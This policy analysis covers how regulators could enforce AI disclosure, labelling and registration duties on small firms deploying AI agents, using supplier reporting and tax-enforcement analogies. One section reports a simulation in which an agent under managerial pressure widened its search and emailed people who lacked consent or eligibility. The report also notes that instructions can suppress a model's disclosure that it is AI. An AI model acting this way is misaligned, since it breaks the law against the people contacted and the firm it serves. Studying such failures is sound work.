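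These figures measure how well four very large companies detect AI content, and they are weak evidence of whether the people who posted it obeyed the law. The AI Act exempts people who post for purely personal reasons, so many people who upload unlabelled deepfakes aren't breaking it. Platforms also commonly strip the machine-readable marks after upload. As with null compliance in New York, an inspector who finds an unmarked image on a salon's Instagram page therefore can't conclude that the salon's image tool failed to mark it. Until 2 December, the tool might not even have needed to, because of the grace period for older systems that Morgan Lewis (2026) describes.

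Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite an August 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics that is more directly relevant to AI agents, because it covered TikTok accounts that use agents to produce content. The owners had put an AI label on 30 per cent of the posts and a disclosure in the caption of another 12 per cent, while TikTok had labelled 1 per cent. The audit took place a year before the EU duty applied, so it is best read as a baseline for the EU's rules.

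*Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether the models underlying customer-facing agents disclose that they are AI. Most did so at high rates in ordinary conditions, but disclosure failed in some common uses, and instructions easily suppressed it. The tests used single exchanges in English. A booking firm that relies on the model to disclose that it is AI could remove the risk of failure by putting a fixed notice at the top of the chat window.

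Telling users that they are talking to an AI, as Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires, can take very little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one company's check of its chatbot against Article 50. The company judged its existing design sufficient, changed nothing in the product, and only had to write a file recording the assessment. Because the company assessed itself, the case is not evidence of how often firms comply.

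Nair (2026) wrote in *Five Weeks, Zero Agent Enforcement* on 7 September that authorities had taken no action and issued no fine under Article 50, and that none of the American cases in Operation AI Comply concerned what an agent did. The article appeared on the news site Forkast, which credits it to a "Forkast mind", and it gives no source for the Article 50 claim. That claim is plausible, but authorities don't have to announce when they open an investigation.

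Nair calls the inaction deliberate and structural, and blames the lack of a legal definition of agents, thin staffing and a preference for easier cases. Five weeks is too short to support that conclusion. An authority that carries out 300 inspections a year would complete about 29 in that time, and the firms it found in breach would still be answering its first letters. The missing definition is also a weak explanation for inaction on Article 50 in particular, because the guidelines name agents. Staffing is the most convincing of the three explanations. Others besides national authorities may also act, since Reed Smith points out that a missing AI disclosure could break EU consumer law.

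### China's registers and Britain's small sites

Rijsbosch and colleagues list China among the places that now require labels on AI-generated content. The Chinese rules also reach small developers through intermediaries. A developer who offers the public a generative AI service built on another company's registered model generally has to register it with the local internet regulator and display the model's name and registration number. App stores must ask developers whether their app generates content with AI and, if it does, check how the app labels it.

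This registration gives the regulator a list of small deployers and a link from each to its model provider, both of which EU authorities lack. It works somewhat like the number that American tax preparers put on every return. Registration shows that a service exists and that someone is responsible for it, but an app store that checks a label when it lists an app learns nothing about how the app treats customers six months later.

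The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces online safety rules that cover services of any size, and it has pursued small sites that it considers especially risky. When it investigated file-sharing services that people used to spread child abuse images, some began to scan uploads automatically, while others blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking ends a site's exposure to British law without making the site any safer. A small company that deploys an AI agent could likewise block customers in another country instead of following that country's rules, and an authority that counted only breaches would record an improvement. Blocking may be the best available result for an abusive site, but if a booking agent is lawful apart from a missing notice, blocking would leave both the company and its customers worse off.

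### An agent in a simulated Hong Kong firm

Counts of notices and labels don't measure how an agent behaves once a small firm is using it. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested this in a simulation of a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month and no security team. The agent could search 415 fictional contact records, look up portfolios, read documents and send emails, which were not actually delivered.

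Its job was to send clients their quarterly results. It could lawfully write only to current clients who counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main version of the data, 14 people qualified. Marketing to people without their consent is a crime in Hong Kong, punishable by up to three years in prison.

Voroshilov ran the test with two sets of instructions. One named the task and the three conditions in a single sentence. The other said only that the agent helped the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. Many small firms presumably write something like the second version, because the compliance consultant knows the conditions and nobody thinks to include them in the agent's instructions.

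Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that the agent had reached too few people. The manager sent up to six of these messages. It never told the agent to break a rule or named anyone to add, and in the most forceful message it asked for "a serious number by end of day". If the agent asked for guidance, the manager told it to use its judgement.

| Instructions | Runs with a wider search than allowed | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
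|---|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions written in | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Vague job description | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

A gap as large as the one between 4 and 13 would arise by chance about one time in 400. In the worst run with the vague instructions, the agent wrote to 220 people, and the firm could not show consent for 131 of them.

When its instructions included the conditions for eligibility, the agent often objected. It pointed out that some records showed consent without a date, and in one run it cited Hong Kong's privacy law, which its instructions never mentioned. It told the manager that "the size of the database is not the relevant measure". The model could evidently recognise the problem, but rarely did so when it hadn't been told who was eligible.

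The firm's records affected which condition the agent ignored. In the main version, ignoring investor status would have widened the pool from 14 people to 94, and ignoring consent would have widened it to 140. The agent ignored investor status and respected consent. In another version, ignoring investor status would have given it only 19 people, while ignoring consent would still have given it 140. The agent ignored consent in all 15 runs of that version. Two firms with the same agent and instructions could therefore break different laws because their records differ. The agent also committed some breaches without pressure. In ten calm runs, it wrote to between one and five people whose eligibility the firm couldn't prove because duplicate records contradicted each other.

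Four simple controls together reduced the number of runs with unlawful emails to zero: a written purpose, a search tool that returned only eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. The log and the check alone also stopped every unlawful email, but the agent kept trying to send them, and in two runs it reached nobody.

Voroshilov tested one invented firm and one task, wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. Nearly all the runs used a single model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A repeat with OpenAI's older GPT-4o failed in the same way, but it had only two runs, and a step limit cut both short. The test shows that this failure can happen easily, but it doesn't measure how common the failure is among real firms.

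The agent's written instructions are still useful to an inspector. Someone reading the firm's sent emails would have found nothing wrong, because each one looked proper and the fault lay in who received it. Reading the instructions takes minutes and would show whether they mention consent. A salon owner who tells her agent to "keep the calendar full", for example, has said nothing about the customers who asked her to stop texting them. Good instructions don't prove good behaviour, since 4 of 15 runs failed with them, but their absence is a warning sign.

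### Ignorance, cost and calculation

Firms in these studies fell short for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

| Cause | Signs of it in the studies | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Employers unaware of Local Law 144 or wrong about its scope; agents with no written limits | State the rule and who it covers in plain words |
| Cost | Employers still looking for an auditor | Templates, more time, a cheaper way to comply |
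| Calculation | Employers that paid for an audit and hid it | A higher chance of detection, or less to lose by complying |

Ignorance includes honest mistakes about whether a rule applies, and firms that look for help may not find it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined 12 tools for working out a firm's duties under the Act. Nine covered the transparency duties in Article 50, but only five covered the duties of deployers of high-risk systems and three covered registration. A salon owner could answer every question truthfully and still get an incomplete list of her duties. If she then broke a rule the tool had missed, fining her would not correct the tool.

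Small firms rarely leave out an AI notice because of the cost, but cost can keep them from getting an annual independent audit, especially when a law has only just created the market for auditors. The documentation that high-risk providers will owe from December 2027 is closer to the audit in burden, so an authority should expect more firms to fall short because they can't manage the work.

A firm may choose not to comply even when compliance costs little, if disclosure itself loses business. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content once it had an AI label. A firm whose agent sells better when customers take it for a person has the same motive to leave out the notice. Sending that firm a letter explaining Article 50 would not help, because it already knows the rule, but inspections would give it a reason to change. Removing a risk that firms fear can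 sometimes work too. Wright and colleagues observe that New York's employers have no "safe harbor", meaning protection from having a published audit used against them. With that protection, employers might have published some of the audits they kept hidden, without any fines.

None of the studies measures how many firms fall into each group. An authority could estimate each group's share to within about ten percentage points by telephoning 100 randomly chosen deployers in breach. People seldom admit that they weighed up a rule and chose to break it, so the answers would overstate ignorance. Whether the firms then comply is better evidence. If the caller explains the rule and emails a sentence to paste in, a deployer who simply didn't know can fix the agent that week. One whose chat window is unchanged a month later probably had another reason.

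## What AI suppliers and platforms could report or enforce

An authority can telephone 100 deployers only if it knows who they are. The suppliers and platforms that small deployers depend on already keep customer accounts with names and payment details. Tax reports worked because of conditions such as the reporting party knowing the relevant fact and gaining nothing by hiding it. Suppliers and platforms meet those conditions for only some AI duties.

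### What each supplier can see

Nannini and colleagues list the outside systems that common kinds of agent connect to. A customer service agent like the booking agent typically uses a customer database, a ticketing tool, a payment gateway and an email or chat service. The paper concludes that an agent provider's basic compliance task is to make a complete inventory of these connections, along with the agent's actions, its data flows and the people it affects. An authority could use the same inventory to identify companies that might report on the agent.

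The model provider sees the most. Each time the booking agent acts, the firm's server sends the provider the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model returns a reply or a request to use a tool, such as the salon's calendar. The provider also knows who pays for the account. But it doesn't see the chat window where the conversation appears, or whether anyone at the salon reviews the agent's work. It may not know that the salon exists, since a firm with 200 salon clients can run all their agents through one account.

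The provider can't see the chat window, so it would be bad at reporting missing AI notices. In the running example, 3,600 of the 10,000 deployers are in breach. Suppose that 40 per cent of the 6,400 that comply put the notice at the top of the window instead of in the agent's messages. A provider that reported every agent whose messages never mention AI would report 6,160 firms, including 2,560 that comply.

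Model providers already scan traffic for breaches of their own terms. According to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), Anthropic's filters for detecting policy violations once added 23 per cent to its computing costs. That fell to about 1 per cent when the company began running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share it flagged. Cost alone therefore no longer rules out scanning, but a scan can detect only what is evident from the text. Whether a salon's "20 per cent off today" is a lie depends on what it charged yesterday, which the provider usually doesn't know.

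Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules while a model is in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially, though it may not be good enough for a regulator. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, but a second rater rechecked seven and gave the same rating to five. The ratings also assume that the deployer cooperates, which the firms an authority most needs reports about probably won't do, although a firm that simply forgot its AI notice usually will.

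A cloud host knows its customer's name and monthly bill. It usually can't tell a booking agent from a newsletter service, because both are ordinary programs that exchange messages with other computers, and the AI model runs on the model provider's machines. Hosts ban illegal uses in their terms but mostly learn of violations from complaints.

App stores and agent marketplaces can open an agent and use it as a customer would, which other suppliers can't easily do. They also know who listed it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires larger marketplaces that connect consumers with traders to collect each trader's name, contact details and company registration number. But marketplaces often do little to check the agents themselves. OpenAI, for example, doesn't review the privacy policies of custom GPTs.

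A marketplace may know little about the people behind its listings. One example is Agentverse, a platform where developers can host, list and find agents. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Agentverse's public registry held more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. Each hosted agent has a cryptographically derived address, which lets others confirm that they are dealing with the same agent as before but doesn't show which company to contact. Dey and Viradecha also found that the platform offered minimal built-in governance controls and that developers could retrieve only recent logs, with no way to search them.

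Payment processors have the best information about who deployers are, since anti-money-laundering law requires them to check the identity of their business customers. They don't know what an agent tells people, but they do see refunds and disputed charges, and card networks can make them drop merchants with too many disputes. If disputes over a booking firm's deposits rise from three a month to thirty, something has gone wrong, though the cause may be a faulty calendar rather than an agent misleading customers.

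The agent's customers see its notice and suffer from its mistakes, but they seldom have a reason to report either. Business customers could have one, as they do with VAT receipts. A salon that risked a fine for buying an unlawful booking agent would demand proof that its agent was lawful. Competitors might also report violations. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that firms that follow local rules have an interest in stopping rivals from gaining an advantage by ignoring them. A rival can test an agent through its chat window as easily as an inspector can, but it also has a motive to report innocent firms.

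| Supplier | Visible from outside | Recorded inside the firm | Behaviour of the agent | Registration or identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Agent's messages, but not the chat window | Instructions and model logs, but not files or staff | Conversations and tool requests, but not the facts behind them | Account holder, but not always the holder's clients |
| Cloud host | Nothing reliable | Server logs, which it rarely opens | Almost nothing | Customer's name, but not whether it runs an agent |
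| App store or marketplace | Can open the agent and check | Can ask for a document | Test runs and reviews; logs if it hosts the agent | Name of the trader or developer |
| Payment processor | Nothing | Nothing | Refunds and disputed charges | Verified legal name and bank account |
| Customers and counterparties | Notice and labels | Nothing | What the agent did to them | Only what the agent displays |

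Neither AI suppliers nor platforms can verify human oversight. A model provider might see that the agent paused for approval and that someone clicked "yes" four seconds later, but not whether that person read anything or had the authority to refuse. An inspector can at least visit the deployer and ask.

### One duty from report to appeal

The duty to give an AI notice is the easiest to trace through a reporting system. A law could require marketplaces and model providers to report every business customer whose agent talks to the public.

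The supplier would start by asking each customer whether it runs such an agent, and could check the answer against the account's activity. A customer whose account handles thousands of short conversations and keeps calling a calendar tool probably runs one, even if it said it doesn't. The report needs to include only the firm's legal name, company number and contact address, and where the public can find the agent. It doesn't need to include conversations or an opinion on whether the firm complies.

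The authority would then match the lists by company number, which would remove duplicates and help to estimate how many small deployers there are, a figure nobody knows now. If a marketplace reported 4,000 firms, a model provider reported 3,000 and 1,200 appeared on both lists, the marketplace would have listed 40 per cent of the provider's firms. If it listed the same share of all deployers, there would be 10,000 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. Firms on one list are probably more likely than average to be on the other, so the true total would be somewhat higher.

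Some reports will be unusable, like the 28 per cent of American card-sales forms that Slemrod and colleagues set aside for 2011. If the reports on the same share of the 10,000 deployers were unusable, and no other supplier's report filled the gap, the authority would have 7,200 usable records. At the pace assumed earlier for quick checks, its 20 inspectors could open all 7,200 chat windows in about five and a half months, and would find about 2,590 agents with no notice.

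Each of those firms would get a letter with a dated screenshot, a sentence to paste in and 30 days to act. If inspectors misread 3 per cent of the compliant agents, about 140 firms would get a letter by mistake. They would only have to send one email, provided that nothing else happened until they had replied. The second round of checks would take another two months. If a tenth of the firms in breach had ignored the letter, about 260 would remain, and the screenshots from the two rounds would be enough evidence to order a correction or impose a fine.

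The authority would only then ask the marketplace to suspend a listing. The firm could appeal first to an official who hadn't handled the case, and later to a court. Its agent would stay online during the appeals unless it was doing serious harm. The two rounds would leave the 20 inspectors time for only about 110 full inspections that year, so even a duty that takes little work to enforce would use up much of a small authority's capacity.

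### Registration and customer checks

The authority can match suppliers' reports by company number, but a complaint about an unlabelled agent comes without one.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a registration system that would give AI agents acting in markets with little supervision a public, lasting identity that leads to an accountable person or firm. Hadfield compares this to the public registers that make it possible to sue a company by recording its legal address and who accepts court papers on its behalf. Agent platforms could run private identity schemes, but these bind only their own members. Dey and Viradecha add that nobody has settled how an agent registered on one platform could prove its identity on another.

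Registration by itself would list mostly the firms that obey rules anyway. Hadfield proposes requiring those who deal with an agent to check its registration, as employers in the United States must check that a new worker is allowed to work there. An authority could then cancel an agent's registration, and its business partners would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch", and it would not require on-site inspections.

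For the booking agent, this could mean a number that appears in the chat window and is attached to every deposit. Almost no salon customers would look it up, so businesses that can automate the check, mainly payment processors and marketplaces, would have to do it. The scheme would also have to record the salons, because they have their own duties, such as labelling deepfakes. One number for the agent plus each salon's company number would probably be enough.

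No country has tested a system in which counterparties must check an agent's registration, although China's registers for generative AI services come close to the registration part. Registration also does not ensure that a firm can pay damages. Hadfield notes that if the law allowed people to sue agents directly, the agents would need to hold assets or insurance.

Know-your-customer duties would require suppliers to verify who their customers are, as banks must before opening an account. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require this of companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. Such a duty wouldn't reach the booking firm, because its servers are far too small. Extending it to every customer of a cloud host would cover millions of websites that have no agent.

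Model providers are a better place for customer checks. Ansari warns that checking requests to a model is harder than checking large training runs, because training runs involve a few big customers while requests are numerous, small and often automated. This makes it harder to judge what each request is for, but a provider could establish identity by verifying the account holder once and relying on the access key that accompanies each request. If an agency runs many clients through one account, the provider still couldn't identify those clients unless it made the agency name each one.

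A customer-check rule lets the authority ask a supplier which firms run agents, so that it can send them routine mailings. To handle a complaint, the authority needs to know which firm runs a particular agent, and a registration number lets it find out.

### When the supplier carries out the duty

Suppliers could also take over some AI duties from deployers, much as employers withhold tax from their workers' wages. The company that makes the chat window could display "AI assistant" whenever an agent is replying, so that a small deployer would comply with Article 50 even if it had never heard of it.

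A supplier's label in the chat window is more reliable than disclosure by the model itself, because instructions can suppress the model's disclosure but not the label. Ansari finds a similar pattern for other controls, with limits in the surrounding platform able to survive retraining that removes the limits inside the model. Customers don't see the window when the agent phones or texts them, so the company that carries the calls or messages would have to add its own label.

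Unlike tax withholding, which an employee can't switch off, most such features would be defaults that the deployer could switch off. Defaults would still do a lot to help firms that don't know the rule comply with it. They would also make the remaining cases easier to interpret, because a deployer who removed the label could hardly claim to have forgotten it. If suppliers reported every removal, the authority would have a short list of firms to check first, though some would have removed the label for a good reason, such as a human taking over the chat.

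Logging is harder to hand over. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much. The records are also spread among companies that don't share them. For the booking agent, the model provider has the conversation, the calendar service has the appointment and the payment processor has the deposit. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording more where an agent could do more harm, and using a shared format that covers which model ran, which tools it used and what data it opened. A supplier could create these records by default, store them for the deployer and release them to an inspector only through the deployer or in response to a legal demand.

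These records are becoming more useful because agents now do more. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026.

Suppliers could also help enforce some duties about behaviour. Few small firms will build a search tool that returns only eligible contacts, like the one in Voroshilov's simulation, but the company that sells them their customer database could do so by hiding from agents any contact without recorded consent. This would still depend on the salon's records being right. A supplier can also support human oversight by making an agent wait for approval, but it can't ensure that the person giving the approval pays attention.

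### Bills that make model developers liable

Reporting duties only work if an authority reads the reports. Liability gives a supplier a reason to watch its customers even if the authority does nothing, because the supplier may have to pay for harm they cause.

Several American proposals from the autumn of 2026 would place liability on model developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim,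 Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act is aimed mainly at the largest developers. According to its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would introduce safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for frontier companies, and leave states free to go further. It would affect the booking firm indirectly if the firm's model provider began to ask more questions or forbid more uses.

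None of these proposals would do much about a missing AI notice, because a customer who didn't know she was talking to a machine has usually lost nothing she could sue for. The word "unintended" could matter too. If the booking agent invents a discount on its own, the developer might have to pay under the SAFE AI Act, but if the firm told it to invent discounts, the developer could argue that the agent did what its operator intended.

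Few American precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm, partly because both the developer and the firm using the model shape what it does (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Read literally, that includes incidents at small deployers, so model providers would have to report their customers' incidents. But the task force didn't specify the consequences of failing to report.

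Some draft laws could push liability towards small deployers instead. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the AI LEAD Act would let a court hold a deployer liable in the developer's place when the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. A two-person firm that built on a cheap foreign model could then be liable for a flaw it could not have found. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a new directive in Europe, which takes effect this month, makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Nannini and colleagues count the directive among the laws that apply to agent providers, so the booking firm may well face such claims.

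Two model bills by the Future of Life Institute try to protect small firms, but they would affect suppliers differently. In its strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) exempts deployers, distributors and infrastructure providers. That spares the booking firm, but the bill then gives a marketplace or cloud host no reason to check on its customers. In its product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. That would give a marketplace a reason to check an agent before listing it. Both bills void contracts in which a leading developer shifts its own liability to its business customers.

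Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse, because society depends heavily on the leading developers to discover the risks. Similarly, a supplier that has to pay if it knew a customer's agent was misleading people may prefer not to scan for such behavior. A duty to report specified facts avoids this problem because the supplier must then collect them.

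### Objections to using suppliers

A deployer can avoid the model provider entirely by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained network, and running it on its own computer. Ansari cites researchers who conclude that controls based on a few large companies would leave such deployments ungoverned. The booking firm would have no reason to run its own model if it could comply by adding one sentence, but it might if record-keeping cost €5,000 a year, the model cost less, and it expected nobody to find it. It would still need to take payments and reach customers, so a payment processor or an app store could identify it. A hobbyist who gives an agent away on a personal website might have no supplier that could report her.

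Liability for publishing the weights wouldn't fill this gap either. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill makes developers liable for downstream use for five years after a release, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't cover an agent that overcharges people for haircuts. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a model's registration when it downloads an open-weight model for its own internal use.

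A country could enforce its rules on foreign deployers through their local customers. Hacker and colleagues argue that most countries can enforce rules against firms on their own territory, but that only a handful can do so against firms elsewhere. A French authority can't easily fine a two-person company in Toronto, but it can reach a salon in Lyon that bought the company's agent, and probably the processor that handles the salon's payments. If buyers had to check an agent's registration, the Toronto company would have to register or lose its French customers. It might choose to leave the French market, as some small websites left the UK when Ofcom investigated them, and French salons would then have fewer lawful agents to choose from.

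Privacy is a serious objection to some kinds of reporting. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run. A booking conversation may mention a pregnancy or an illness, and the agent's instructions may be the small firm's main trade secret. A report that contains only the firm's name, number and agent address avoids nearly all of this, much as the American card-sales form gives total sales but not individual purchases. Hadfield suggests that the government keep developers' disclosures about their models confidential, as it does with tax information, and Srikumar and Nguyen want a log format to specify from the start who can read the records and for how long. Reports on an agent's behaviour are harder to make harmless because the evidence is the conversation itself, which is a good reason to examine conversations only after complaints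 or during inspections.

Suppliers could also cut off firms that have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 deployers run seriously deceptive agents, and a provider's scan catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 585 firms, 495 of them wrongly. A provider that closed every flagged account would shut out more than five lawful firms for each deceptive one, and fear of a large fine could make that look like the safe choice. Having staff review each alert would only partly solve this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 per cent of staff in security monitoring centres experience burnout.

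The law can reduce this risk by having suppliers report the facts and leaving decisions about punishment to the authority. A supplier would still need the power to stop an agent that is emptying bank accounts, but it should have to give reasons at once and offer a review by a person. The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to explain such decisions to their users, and larger platforms must handle complaints about them. It probably doesn't cover a model provider that cuts off a business customer or a payment processor that closes an account. Those cut-offs can do the most damage, because a small firm may need weeks to rebuild its agent on another model.

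Suppliers may lose customers by reporting them. If one marketplace reported its sellers and another didn't, the sellers in breach would have the strongest reason to move. Imposing the reporting duty on every supplier on the same day would remove much of that incentive. The EU did this when its tax rules made platforms report sellers' earnings. The authority could also check whether suppliers comply with little extra work. When an inspector finds an agent through a complaint, she can ask which companies supply it and look up whether they reported it.

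Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that the government license private companies to regulate AI firms. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of errors, the licensed companies would compete to turn them into practical requirements, and each AI firm would choose one of these companies. The licensed companies wouldn't depend on selling models or hosting, but like Gujarat's pollution auditors, they would depend on clients who could leave for a more lenient rival. The government would oversee them to prevent false reports, and that oversight would probably need the same random repeat checks.

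Finally, these arrangements would give large companies more control over small ones. A model provider that sells its own booking agent could study a rival's instructions in the name of compliance, or suspend the rival just before Christmas. Limiting reports to a few fixed facts, banning suppliers from using them for anything but compliance and leaving suspensions to the authority would remove most of that power. A firm that relies on one supplier for its AI label, logs and consent filter would still find it hard to leave, even if the supplier doubled its prices. A shared log format would at least let the firm take its records with it.

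## Five enforcement designs compared for one regulator

The authority in the running example oversees 10,000 small deployers, and its 20 inspectors complete 300 inspections a year. It could start by inspecting firms, writing to them, publicising a case, having suppliers report breaches, or having suppliers carry out the duty themselves.

The example has so far used a breach rate of 36 per cent, taken from British taxpayers, who were used to filing returns. AI duties are newer and many deployers have never heard of them, so the comparison assumes that only 30 per cent comply at the start, which leaves 7,000 firms in breach. Nearly all the other inputs are also guesses.

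| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers that comply at the start | 30% | Guess |
| Breaches an inspector finds on a visit | 70% | Guess |
| Visits that meet a breach, with good targeting | 90% | Guess |
| Deployers the authority can write to | 40% | Guess |
| Breaches that a letter ends | 20% | Uruguayan letters |
| Deployers whose suppliers take part | 70% | Guess |
| Breaches that a supplier detects | 90% | Guess |
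| Compliant firms that a supplier wrongly flags | 2% | Guess |
| Offenders that keep a supplier's default setting | 80% | Guess |

The calculation also assumes that breaches are equally common among firms the authority or a supplier can reach and firms they can't. This probably overstates how well letters and enforcement through suppliers work, because a firm with a proper address and a paid account is more likely to have read the rules.

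### Inspections and letters

If the authority picks its 300 firms at random, 210 of them (70 per cent) are in breach, and inspectors find 147 of those breaches (70 per cent of 210). If all 147 firms then comply, compliance rises from 30 to about 31.5 per cent.

Good targeting raises the number of visits to firms in breach to 270 and the number of breaches found to 189. That is only 42 more than random visits find, because when most firms are in breach, a random visit usually reaches one. Inspectors' skill matters more. If they missed as much as New York City's reviewers, who caught one potential problem in 17, the 210 random visits to firms in breach would uncover about 12 breaches.

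Targeting everything also has a risk that isn't counted in the 189. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a paper on how the IRS could choose whom to audit, notes that broad deterrence needs some randomness, since people who know they won't be audited might stop complying. In the example, if one in fifty of the 3,000 compliant firms worked out that it was safe and stopped complying, the authority would lose 60 firms, more than the 42 it would gain.

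Letters could reach 4,000 deployers, of whom 2,800 are in breach. If a fifth of those in breach comply after getting a letter, that is 560 firms. Bérgolo and colleagues gave a higher figure of 24 per cent in a January 2020 draft, which would mean 672 firms, but their method overstates the effect.

Even the estimate of 560 firms assumes that because the Uruguayan letters recovered about a fifth of the missing money, similar letters would get a fifth of firms to comply. But many firms could each have paid a little more, whereas a firm either displays an AI notice or doesn't. An experiment in Costa Rica is a better match because it counted firms. Brockmeyer, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Casting a Wider Tax Net*, tested emails to registered firms that hadn't filed tax returns. Emails with a credible threat of enforcement raised the share that paid by 3.4 percentage points. The same gain among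 2,800 offenders would be 95 firms, fewer than the 147 from random inspections, but the emails would take a small fraction of the staff time.

The effect in Costa Rica lasted more than two years. If it instead faded as it did in Uruguay, half the gain would disappear in the second year for any duty the firm has to repeat, leaving 280 of the 560.

### One publicised case

Publicity about one workplace reduced violations at similar workplaces nearby by 73 per cent, according to Johnson. For the same to happen with AI agents, other deployers would have to see the news, recognise the same fault in their own agents and fear how someone else who had seen it would react, as employers apparently feared how their workers would.

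The result depends almost entirely on how many similar firms hear of the case. If 20 do, 14 of them would be in breach, and a 73 per cent response would bring about 10 into compliance. If 140 do, which is roughly what Johnson's comparison with 210 inspections implies, the response would bring in 72. If a trade association emailed the story to all 10,000 and they reacted as strongly, 5,110 more would comply. If nobody takes on the role the workers had, the number could be zero. There is no evidence for choosing one of these inputs over the others, so no single figure is justified.

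The 73 per cent also measures violations per visit rather than firms, so an employer that fixed three out of four hazards counts towards it. Johnson cites a survey of 233 manufacturers in which those who remembered more enforcement cases against others were more likely to have improved their environmental performance. But managers who already care about the rules probably also pay more attention to news of enforcement.

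### Following up 4,410 reports

Participating suppliers cover 7,000 deployers, of which 4,900 are in breach and 2,100 are compliant. If suppliers detect 90 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the compliant firms, they report 4,410 offenders and 42 compliant firms. At 300 inspections a year, the authority would need almost 15 years to visit all 4,452. It therefore has to send notices without visiting first, and make them easy for firms to answer.

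The IRS has worked this way for decades. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received almost 4.6 billion information returns from third parties and closed 505,514 audits (IRS, 2025). Its Automated Underreporter Program compares the third-party reports with what taxpayers declare and contacts those whose figures don't match. The program closed 987,460 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, about twice the number of audits (IRS's *Compliance presence*).

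Cases of this kind take far less work than inspections. Guttman and Shropshire report that the IRS closed about 3.7 million of them in the 2015 fiscal year with about 1,740 staff-years, or more than 2,100 per staff-year. At that pace, about two of the example's 20 inspectors could handle all 4,452 reports, and the authority would do only about 30 fewer inspections. A missing registration number is probably as quick to process as a tax mismatch, but a questionable risk assessment takes longer.

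Even the IRS can't follow up on every discrepancy it finds. According to TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, the agency's computers found discrepancies on more than 20 million individual returns a year in the middle of the last decade. The IRS closed fewer than one case for every five it found. TIGTA also found 264,346 mismatches over four tax years for people paid through nine gig-economy companies, and says the IRS's matching program never selected many of those mismatches. Reports from a new type of supplier can easily pile up in the same way.

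When an authority can't follow up every case, its choice of cases matters. The IRS left 114,088 discrepancies in employers' returns for 2013 unworked. TIGTA (2017) calculated that 23,184 of them, chosen for their potential instead of at random, would have been worth more than $128 million. It also found 3,137 employers with a discrepancy the year before. An AI authority could likewise start with firms that two suppliers report or that appear again after a notice.

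### False flags

In the example, fewer than 1 per cent of the notices go to firms that did nothing wrong, which tax data suggest is optimistic. TRAC's *IRS Computerized Document Matching Program* reports that computers flagged 11.9 million returns in 1997 and staff reviewed 3.1 million of them. Staff dropped 30 per cent of the reviewed returns without contacting anyone, and a fifth of the taxpayers they did contact needed no adjustment. More than four in ten of the reviewed flags therefore led to no change.

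Errors also remain after review. *Most Automated Underreporter Program Notices Are Correct; However, Additional Oversight Is Needed*, a 2008 audit, found inaccurate information in 7 of 138 sampled notices, or 5.1 per cent. At that rate, about 227 notices in the example would be faulty.

When anyone can see from outside whether a firm is meeting a duty, the authority can open each reported agent before it writes to the firm. At 800 quick checks per inspector a year, 4,452 reports take 5.6 inspector-years, the time needed for 83 full inspections. That seems worthwhile, because a wrong notice does more harm than its small cost suggests. The IRS mailed 3.8 million matching notices for tax year 2010, and the National Taxpayer Advocate's *The Preservation of Fundamental Taxpayer Rights Is Critical* estimates that 45 per cent received a response. If the authority fined every firm that didn't respond,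 and wrongly flagged AI deployers responded at the same rate, 23 of the 42 wrongly flagged deployers would be fined for a breach they hadn't committed.

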